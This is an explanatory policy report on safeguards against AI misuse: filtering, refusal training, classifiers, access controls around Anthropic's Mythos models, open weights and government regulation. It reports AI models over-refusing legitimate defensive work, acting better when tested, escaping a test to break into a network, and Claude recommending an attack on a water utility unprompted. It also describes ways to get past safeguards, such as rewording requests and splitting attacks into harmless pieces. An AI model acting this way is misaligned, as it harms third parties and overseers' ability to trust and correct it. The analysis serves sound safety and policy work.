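The main drawback of filtering is that it removes the knowledge for everyone, including vaccine researchers. A crude filter also removes harmless text. If a 400-page virology textbook contains two dangerous pages, discarding the whole book also discards 398 useful pages. A result from January 2026, summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, suggests that companies can do better by filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents.

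An attacker who finds a document that was filtered out of a model's training data can paste it into the conversation, and the model can then use it. Gaps in the filter are also hard to fix. Training a leading model costs tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Rescorla, so a company that finds a gap won't want to retrain. It could try "unlearning", or removing knowledge from a finished model, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes doubts about whether this works at scale and whether the knowledge stays removed.

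Filtering is much less suitable for hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Claude Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. Anthropic could not filter out hacking skills without making the model worse at programming, which is a large part of what its customers pay for. Filtering works best on narrow subjects that few honest users need.

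### Training the model to refuse

After the main training, companies train the model further on a much smaller set of examples that teach it to be helpful and to decline dangerous requests. This is far cheaper than retraining the model from scratch, and more flexible than filtering. A model can learn to explain to a doctor how a nerve agent affects the body while refusing to explain how to make one.

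However, the model has to judge whether a request is legitimate, and *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the evidence for this comes from the user. A hospital's security staff and a ransomware gang could use exactly the same words to ask for help finding weaknesses in the hospital's network. The Chinese hackers who used Claude in 2025 said they were doing defensive testing, and Boko Haram's trained users learned to rephrase their requests.

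Models can also give different answers to the same question, so someone who keeps repeating a refused request may eventually get an answer, unless the company notices the failed attempts.

Refusal training can lead a model to turn down harmless requests from honest users. Rescorla observes that these users then have a reason to reword the request and try again, as an attacker would. A student who rewords a clumsily phrased chemistry question may therefore look suspicious.

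### Monitoring

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check requests and answers with separate AI systems called classifiers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. If they flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead, and Anthropic told the user.

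Anthropic tested these safeguards by offering outsiders rewards for finding a universal jailbreak, a way round the safeguards that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of trying. This is encouraging, but 20 hackers working full-time would put in 1,000 hours in little more than a week. AISI also made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and costly that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale.

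The classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Even at that low rate, nearly all of the flagged sessions were probably harmless. Suppose that 100 out of a million sessions are malicious, and the classifiers flag 40,000, including all 100. Then 99.75% of the flagged sessions are false alarms.

Classifiers also affect some users much more than others, which an average doesn't show. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the older model, so a biologist could hardly use it for work, while a novelist might never notice the classifiers. Anthropic's later cut of about 85% in blocked biology requests therefore mattered a great deal to scientists. Classifiers are also becoming cheaper to run and more accurate. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, companies can reduce both running costs and errors by combining them with probes, which read signals inside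 the model.

Checking requests one at a time can miss an attack split into harmless-looking pieces. To look for patterns across many requests, Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including business customers' data. It promises not to train models on this data and logs every time an employee looks at it. A law firm whose clients forbid such storage would still have to use a weaker model.

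Anthropic's monitoring led it to ban 832 accounts in a year, but nobody knows how many people who misuse AI go undetected. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker with no background in industrial control systems who used Claude to scout for targets in early 2026. Without being asked, Claude identified the control interface of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and recommended attacking it. The attacker followed the recommendation, but the attack failed.

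ThreatDown, a security company, also found that some of the most active criminal AI tools rent their models from mainstream providers. A provider could therefore cut off all of a tool's customers by closing the tool's account, at least until the owner opens another.

Attackers can also look for the company with the weakest defences. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found in tests in July 2026 that the cost of getting round safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between leading models. Strong filters at one company may therefore mainly send attackers to another.

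### Access control and the Mythos models

AI companies can monitor requests to try to work out whether a user means harm. They can also control access based on what they know about the user, so a verified security researcher can get help that a stranger can't.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos models is the best-known example. On 7 April 2026 it announced that only selected organisations would get Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

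Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes how the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. To use invented figures, if a model finds 50 flaws a week in a program and its maintainers can fix 20, 270 will remain unfixed after nine weeks.

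Their head start lasted only nine weeks. On 9 June, Anthropic released a version of the technology to the public as Fable 5, and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 lacks the cyber safeguards. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that the company moved quickly, having considered no existing safeguards sufficient less than three months earlier. Anthropic says its safeguards had improved enough. Outside tests partly support this, although AISI's progress towards a jailbreak suggests that the margin was not large.

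#### The suspension in June

Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's statement as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

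The dispute was about how serious a jailbreak has to be to justify withdrawing a model. WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't think verbal evidence of a jailbreak was enough to withdraw models that customers were already using. The two sides had no agreed scale for judging this. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed one, similar to the scale that security experts use for software flaws. According to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026), it grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

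The suspension also showed that a company can't control access by nationality or any other personal characteristic without checking who its users are. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need such checks. The checks would take honest users some time and reduce their privacy somewhat.

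Anthropic has kept the two-level arrangement. In September it released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

#### What critics said

Some people suspected that the April restriction was a sales technique. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit users asked whether the excitement was hype or marketing. Commenters recalled GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first withheld over safety concerns. The developer Simon Willison disagreed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), he accepted that the software industry needed time to prepare.

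A company can restrict a model for good reasons and also benefit from the publicity. It is reasonable to suspect a marketing motive, because calling a product too dangerous to sell makes it seem very powerful. But Anthropic didn't invent the danger. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated attack, whereas GPT-2 could do little more than write passable text.

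The choice of partners is easier to criticise. Most of the launch partners were large American companies, which could check their own code while smaller competitors waited. Choosing them was probably the quickest way to protect the most people, since billions use their software, but it also gave rich companies an advantage they hadn't earned. And the more organisations have access, the harder it is to keep attackers out. If 200 organisations each give 50 employees access to the model, stealing one of those 10,000 people's passwords could be enough to get in.

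### Testing before release

The decision to restrict Mythos Preview depended on tests of what it could do. Companies also test how well the safeguards hold, and use the results to decide whether to release a model and on what conditions. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, argues that a company can't wait for severe harm to happen before deciding how to prevent it. Testing inconveniences legitimate users less than the other practices do, since it mostly makes them wait longer for a new model.

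Twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks in 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*. They set out how a company will test for severe risks and respond to what it finds. Implementation has been mixed, and outsiders struggle to check whether companies keep their promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and that there is little evidence of how well safeguards work across real-world uses.

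Safety tests can also be misleading. The report says models have learned to tell them apart from ordinary use, so a model may behave better in a test than it will afterwards.

### Several imperfect layers

Each safeguard sometimes fails, so companies combine several, an approach known as defence in depth. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that this strengthens protection against misuse.

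How much layered safeguards help depends on whether they fail together. If three layers each stop 80% of attempts, only 0.8% of attempts get through when the layers' failures are unrelated, but 20% do when whatever gets past the first layer always gets past the others. The real figure is probably in between, because a convincing story about defensive testing could get a request past both the model and a classifier. Account checks help because they don't depend on the story.

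### What happens after a download

When someone downloads an open-weight model, only the safeguards built into its weights remain. Rescorla writes that users can reverse one of these, refusal training, fairly easily and with little loss of the model's ability. In July 2026 ThreatDown counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. People had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days.

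The 22 million downloads don't measure how many criminals use these models, because one person or program can download many models, and plenty of users just want to write violent fiction or avoid pointless refusals.

The sites that host altered models could remove them. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* considers mistakes by distributors as well as by developers and governments. Removal would make the models harder for casual users to find, but they would probably keep spreading, as the hacking tool ARTEX did after GitHub took it down.

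Filtering dangerous material out of the training data offers the best protection once a model has been downloaded, because the model never contained the dangerous knowledge. Someone could still add it by training the model on the missing material, but they would first have to find that material and know how to use it.

Restricting the best closed models mainly delays misuse. The NCSC and Rescorla estimate that open-weight models trail them by between four months and a year. Rescorla notes that two recent Chinese models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, are already competitive on some tasks, so the gap may be smaller for particular abilities.

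A software company can use a six-month delay to find and fix flaws, and those flaws stay fixed when the open-weight models arrive. There is no similar fix for the human body's vulnerability to a new pathogen, and six months is very little time to prepare vaccines or hospitals. Restriction therefore gives more lasting protection against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, even though a biological attack could do far more harm.

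### Distillation

The gap would probably be wider without distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. The new model gains some of the stronger model's abilities at a much lower cost. Anthropic worries that a developer could then release a model with those abilities but without appropriate safeguards.

According to Rescorla, OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported unauthorised distillation by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Anthropic has also named Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Moonshot's attempt involved more than 3 million exchanges with Claude, equal to about 0.15% of the more than 2 billion queries OpenAI was reportedly answering each day in 2025. Distillers can hide by mixing in innocent questions and disguising where their requests come from. Filters for distillation may also catch honest researchers who send a model thousands of similar questions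 to study it.

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026).

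They are right that it is standard, and it isn't illegal in itself. The American companies object because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using their models' outputs to build competitors. In its technical report on R1, DeepSeek doesn't describe training on OpenAI's models, but acknowledges that the training data may have included some AI-generated text.

It is unclear how much distillation matters. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If distillation is only one factor, even a perfect defence against it would delay the next open-weight models but not stop them.

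### For and against open weights

Open-weight models are very useful to people who want to prevent misuse. Researchers need models they can tamper with to develop safeguards that survive tampering, and the *Deep Ignorance* team published its models for others to study. A security team can use an open-weight model to analyse malware that a hosted model refuses to discuss. A hospital can also run one without sending patients' records to an AI company.

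Open weights also make power less concentrated. If a few companies own every capable model, they decide who may use AI and for what, and a government can put pressure on them. The order of 12 June cut off customers worldwide from Fable 5 for more than two weeks. Nobody could have taken away a model that people had already downloaded. For anyone who fears arbitrary governments, that is a good argument for open weights, but terrorists could also keep using a downloaded model, which is a good argument against them.

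Rescorla cites a letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies argue that restricting open-weight models would harm American innovation. Nvidia has an interest in the outcome because it sells the chips that run these models. Rescorla's own argument is that capable open-weight models are already widely available, so restricting them would do little to stop people with illicit purposes.

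This argument is convincing for fraud and routine hacking, because today's models are good enough for both, but less convincing for abilities that no open-weight model has yet, since a company can still decide not to publish its next model. A published model that seems safe may also become dangerous later if someone finds a better way to remove its safeguards.

*Beyond the Binary* looks for options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One sensible policy would be to publish most models but withhold the weights of any that tests show could help substantially with a weapon of mass killing. But every leading developer would have to follow this rule, including the Chinese companies that make the best open-weight models, because an attacker needs only one model.

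An AI company can't stop suppliers from selling dangerous ingredients for chemical and biological weapons, even if it refuses to explain how to use them. Rescorla expects defence against these weapons to depend largely on measures in the physical world, such as restricting the ingredients and detecting attempts to buy them. The Frontier Model Forum also calls for measures across society to complement technical safeguards.

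## What can governments do against misuse?

The June 2026 warning attributed to CSER called on governments to strengthen their safety measures, and nobody has found a more specific request. The 2018 report, its probable source, was not much more specific. Its first recommendation was that policy-makers work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and reduce malicious uses of AI.

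Governments can control which models companies release, who may use them, and who can buy the materials for a weapon. They can also prepare companies, hospitals and police forces for attacks these controls don't prevent.

### Controlling the model

A government can test models before release, require a licence, or give itself the power to block a dangerous one. If this works, the attacker never gets the dangerous ability, so nobody has to detect the plot. AI companies bear most of the burden, through delays and extra staff, and honest users wait longer for better models.

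Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory testing in the United States in 2025. Developers of models above a certain computing threshold would have to submit them to the Department of Energy before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

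Licensing used to have more support, including from OpenAI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on a milder rule requiring companies to write and publish safety frameworks. This costs little and lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. But a company with a lax framework could release a dangerous model without breaking any promise.

Compulsory testing also needs capable testers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a blueprint for American regulation, argues that a testing requirement is only as strong as the capacity of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. Suppose a new frontier model appears every two weeks, roughly the pace METR counted in summer 2025, and CAISI can test only one model at a time, taking three weeks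 for each. After a year it would have tested 17 of 26 models. It would then have to delay releases, rush the tests or hire more people.

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, makes a similar point in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). He recalls that early laws protecting children in mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. In 1833 Britain created a factory inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills.

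With only about five frontier companies to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a private assessment industry would have to start from scratch.

Companies object to giving outsiders access. NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the audits and data sharing in an earlier draft of one American bill could endanger trade secrets and private records, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The worry is reasonable, because an assessor with access to every leading company's secrets would be a valuable target for a hostile state. But it is a stronger reason to require strict security at the assessor than to let companies judge their own models.

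### Controlling access

Export controls restrict which countries or foreign nationals may use a product. Customer checks require a company to find out who is opening an account, as banks do. Either can stop an attacker from getting a model, and customer checks also give police a name to investigate afterwards. These checks might have hindered Boko Haram's AI units, whose members changed accounts after refusals.

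These checks take up honest users' time and reduce their privacy. A government that can find out who uses a chatbot may also find out who asked it about abortion, asylum or a banned opposition party. Governments could limit this danger by requiring checks only for the most sensitive abilities, so that most people could get help with everyday tasks without showing identification. They could also make police get a court order before seeing the records.

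Nationality is a poor guide to who is dangerous. A US ban on foreigners using AI models doesn't stop an American fraudster, but it cuts off a Japanese hospital that wants to find flaws in its own network. The ban works better against hostile states, though an intelligence agency can probably get around it by obtaining a false identity or setting up a company abroad.

### Controlling materials

Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence needs pieces of DNA, which many laboratories order from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Staff then review suspicious orders. Screening can stop an attack whichever AI model advised the attacker, including an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

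Screening DNA orders may become more valuable as models improve, because more attackers may know what to order. In Active Site's laboratory trial, many novices failed because they chose the wrong pieces of DNA, and newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices.

Suppliers have to pay for software and staff to screen orders, and customers sometimes have to wait. Some of the largest suppliers formed a consortium in 2009 to screen voluntarily, but competitors that don't screen gain an advantage by avoiding the expense. A legal requirement would remove that advantage within one country. A supplier in another country could still sell to an attacker, so governments would need to agree on common rules.

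Screening can also miss dangerous orders. An attacker might split an order between several companies, none of which sees the whole sequence, or buy a machine that makes DNA. In 2025 researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in the journal *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often failed to recognise them. They worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most but not all of the dangerous designs.

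The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, requires its members to declare and control certain chemicals. To help stop homemade bombs, EU law requires sellers to report suspicious purchases of common explosive ingredients within 24 hours. An attacker with one of the bomb plans that GAO obtained from chatbots would still have to buy the ingredients without making such a seller suspicious.

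These rules inconvenience farmers, cleaners and others who buy the same chemicals for ordinary work, and some of them will come under unfair suspicion. The rules also do little against a group like Boko Haram, which captures weapons and controls territory.

### Withstanding attacks

Resilience is society's ability to withstand and recover from an attack. If a company patches its systems quickly, fewer break-ins succeed, and if it keeps good backups, a criminal who encrypts its files has less power to demand a ransom. Public health agencies can detect an outbreak early and keep stocks of masks and medicines. Police and banks can close the accounts that receive stolen money.

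Taxpayers and ordinary organisations, including many that have never used AI, pay for most of these measures. In return, they get protection that is useful even if predictions about AI turn out to be wrong, because disease monitoring also helps in a natural epidemic and a hospital's backups also help after a fire.

Governments can also make whoever is best able to prevent a harm pay for it, as Britain does by requiring banks to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud. But to stop fraud, banks have to look closely at customers' behaviour, and if they share that information, someone whom one bank wrongly suspects could have trouble at all of them.

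### The United States

The American government improvised its strongest intervention so far. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used an export control power to order that foreign nationals be cut off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, rather than relying on Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary reviews of frontier models before release.

Five Democratic senators criticised the order in a letter of 3 August (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). They wrote that the department had cited an undisclosed security concern, later described as a narrow jailbreak finding, and had negotiated privately with Anthropic for 18 days. Some trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, four days before the department lifted all the controls. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after discussions with the government.

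The senators accepted that the government might have had real security concerns, but objected that it had no public standard for restricting a model and no clear way for a company to appeal. They feared that customers would turn to Chinese models, which the American government can't suddenly switch off. They cited the share price of a Chinese AI company on a US trade blacklist, which had roughly doubled after the suspension. One share price is weak evidence, but a business that lost its main AI tool for more than two weeks would have good reason to look for a second supplier.

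Congress has been slow to replace improvised measures with law. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). As of 4 December, none of the three main proposals to regulate frontier AI had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer.

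| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | Distinctive features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Approval required before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

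The MONITOR Act would do most to stop a dangerous model from reaching attackers, but it depends most on the regulator's capacity to test. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule covers unintended actions, so it mainly addresses system failures rather than misuse. Most of that Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match the cyber abilities of today's best models during 2027.

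#### What the FRONTIER Act would cover

The FRONTIER Act's sponsor has revised it since July, but the original version shows how such a law might work. The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers of these models would have to publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also need continual assessment by a licensed independent organisation. The penalty for most violations would be up to $1 million a day.

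A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but can miss capable models. A company that uses distillation, for example, may need far less computing power and so could stay below the limit.

The bill also defined catastrophic risk narrowly. A model would have to contribute materially to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Misuse would count only if the model helped with a cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and that help wasn't otherwise public. Fraud and disinformation would fall outside the definition, as would help with an ordinary homemade bomb, however many people it killed. This is reasonable for a law about catastrophes, but it leaves out most of the harm people have so far done with AI.

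Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, far longer than the June suspension, so the bill wouldn't necessarily have restored access sooner. But the government would have had to explain the order and set conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could have demanded a quick hearing to make the government justify it. Anthropic would also have received notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

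#### State laws

The July version would have stopped states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting requirements for frontier companies. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, according to Transformer.

Companies prefer a single national rule because complying with many different ones is expensive. But a weak federal law that cancels stronger state laws could leave people less safe than no federal law at all. Bullock makes this objection to another bill, the Great American AI Act, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). He considers the bill the best federal framework proposed by July, but thinks its sweeping override of state laws would make it do more harm than good as written.

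### The European Union

The EU already has a binding law, the AI Act. It presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce serious risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

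These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

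The duties also apply to open-weight models that pose systemic risk. But the Act doesn't require approval before release, and an order to withdraw such a model would come too late. Four months is too short to judge whether the threat of a fine makes developers test properly before release, because the Commission must investigate a company and hear its defence before fining it.

A voluntary European code that helps companies comply names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. The first three overlap heavily with the CSER report's warning. Ordinary fraud isn't on the list, so Europe, like the sponsors of the American bills, leaves it mostly to banks, police and other laws.

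### Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the world's most capable government testers of AI, with over a hundred technical experts according to Narayan, but Britain has no general law on frontier AI. The institute relies on companies' cooperation, and they can ignore its findings. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 30 November 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations.

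Burnham wants an international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he hopes the G20 group of large economies will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety in November 2027. It would cover human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and directing AI towards good uses while keeping it from bad actors. The government has no timetable for an AI bill, although Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for one in September. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) says the government is struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

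An international agreement would be more useful than a British law alone, because few of the leading models are British. But by November 2027, open-weight models may already have the abilities that today's safeguards are meant to contain. Burnham acknowledged that governments may need to start before the summit.

The government is moving faster on resilience. It plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill would also cover data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Including these IT companies makes sense because a break-in at one can give an attacker access to many customers.

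The bill doesn't yet cover government services, even though the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, recently suffered a serious attack. The government has promised to review whether to include them. News reports said Burnham had called the attack "AI-enabled", but his office said only that its speed and nature suggested AI tools and that investigations were continuing. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Burnham also told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, but he gave no totals.

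Burnham also cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute said it remained highly uncertain about this. The letter is mainly about AI that builds better AI, which is a different problem from misuse. If ministers concentrate on loss of control, independent testing should help with both problems, but it is no substitute for patching council computers or catching fraudsters.

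#### The spy chief's warning

Blaise Metreweli, head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence agency, spoke about AI misuse at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December. Associated Press' *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) reports that MI6 is tracking the risk of "rogue actors" using AI to develop chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. She also mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and on the cryptography that protects the global economy, and said to expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption ahead".

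Her list resembles the one in the June 2026 warning, and MI6 may have secret evidence for it. But reports of her speech include no cases or figures, so outsiders can't tell whether she was describing known plots or possibilities. Her prediction about cyber disruption is the easiest to believe because public evidence from that autumn already supports it.

Metreweli urged developers to open their laboratories to testing and keep humans involved in key decisions. She also argued that no country can make AI safe alone, because "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere". This is especially true of open-weight models, the best of which come from China.

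### China

China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet ifeng. Such standards could apply from choosing the training data to retiring the system.

For attacks outside China, the most important time to act is before a developer publishes a model's weights. China's existing rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public inside the country, so they do nothing about a criminal abroad who downloads a Chinese model. If the new standards required developers to test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, they could reduce misuse worldwide more than another American law would. They would make little difference outside China if they mainly controlled what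 chatbots tell Chinese users.

The Chinese government has its own reasons to want the stricter version, since criminals and terrorists could also use Chinese models to attack China. But free models win Chinese companies customers around the world. Other governments could offer to apply the same tests to their own companies, so that neither side loses business by being careful.

### Control or resilience?

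In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but they expect the pace of human and organisational change to determine how quickly its effects appear. They want governments to reform institutions accordingly.

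Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. An email provider or bank can see context that the model lacks, such as who sent a message or where the money went.

Their argument is strongest for fraud and routine hacking, where freely available models are already good enough for attackers. Controls on new models come too late to prevent these crimes, but better banking checks and faster patching work whichever model the attacker uses.

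Preparedness offers weaker protection against biological weapons, because even a well-prepared country could lose many people before a vaccine was ready. If tests show that a new model would help someone start an epidemic, it is much better to withhold the model than to rely on hospitals to cope. Screening DNA orders is also valuable, because it doesn't depend on controlling every model.

Control and resilience are compatible when defenders use the time gained through control to become more resilient. The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview gave software companies a nine-week head start, which would have achieved almost nothing if they hadn't used it to fix flaws.

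Controls on AI models and better resilience compete for money. Suppose, with invented figures, that attacks would cause £100 million of damage a year, and that each policy would halve whatever damage remained. Either one alone would save £50 million, and adding the other would save only £25 million more. A government with a small budget should therefore choose between them separately for each threat instead of assuming that it needs equal amounts of both.

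Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Only part of that is for resilience, and the whole sum is less than British bank customers lost to authorised payment fraud in 2025. The three American proposals concentrate on AI developers. Resilience gets less attention from legislators than the models do, though Kapoor and colleagues may be wrong that it is the most neglected defence.

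Control can weaken resilience. The American senators' letter describes how, in July, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into another company's network. The victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the leading American models refused too many of its requests. Programmes that give vetted defenders fuller access can reduce this problem, but a hospital's only IT employee may not have applied to one before an attack. Governments that require stricter safeguards should also require a way for victims to get help quickly at any hour, without a long application.

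## How well have such warnings held up, and what do experts expect now?

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which is probably the basis for the June 2026 warning, is old enough for its forecasts to be checked. It covered only AI that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or was plausible within five years. That period ended in February 2023, although the University of Cambridge publicised the report as a warning about the coming decade. Its 26 authors came from CSER, the University of Oxford, OpenAI and elsewhere, and two, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later helped to found Anthropic.

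They looked at three areas: digital security (hacking and the tricks that help hackers), physical security (attacks with drones and other robots) and political security (propaganda, fake videos and state surveillance).

In all three, they expected AI to expand existing threats by making attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets. They also expected new threats, such as convincing imitations of a person's voice. The typical attack would become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace. Their main reason was that AI lets an attacker tailor an attack to each of many victims, which Carlini and colleagues also argued seven years later.

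Brundage and colleagues made four recommendations. Policy-makers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. The field should borrow good practices from older ones such as computer security, where red-teaming was already common. More kinds of people should join the discussion, including ethicists, businesses and the general public.

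### Six scenarios from 2018

The 2018 report includes about 20 scenarios, offered as illustrations and not as "definitive forecasts", so a scenario that never happened isn't exactly a mistake. But they were meant to be plausible, so it is fair to ask how many had come true by February 2023.

| Scenario | First clear case | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic fake video of a state leader | In March 2022, Meta removed a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to surrender | On time |
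| An impostor who looks like someone else on a video call | The Arup fraud, January 2024 | 11 months late |
| AI that does much of a hacker's work and adapts to the target | GTG-1002's campaign, September 2025 | About two and a half years late |
| AI-assisted ransomware that infects hundreds of millions of devices | None known | Has not happened |
| Terrorists who use autonomous vehicles or robots to deliver explosives | None known | Has not happened |
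| Personalised messages that target voters in swing districts | Unclear | Untestable |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The Ukrainian video met the deadline, but it was crude and hardly "highly realistic". The Arup video was apparently a recording, whereas the scenario described a live impostor. An AI-run attack earlier than GTG-1002's may have gone unnoticed, so the hacking scenario may have come true sooner than it seems.

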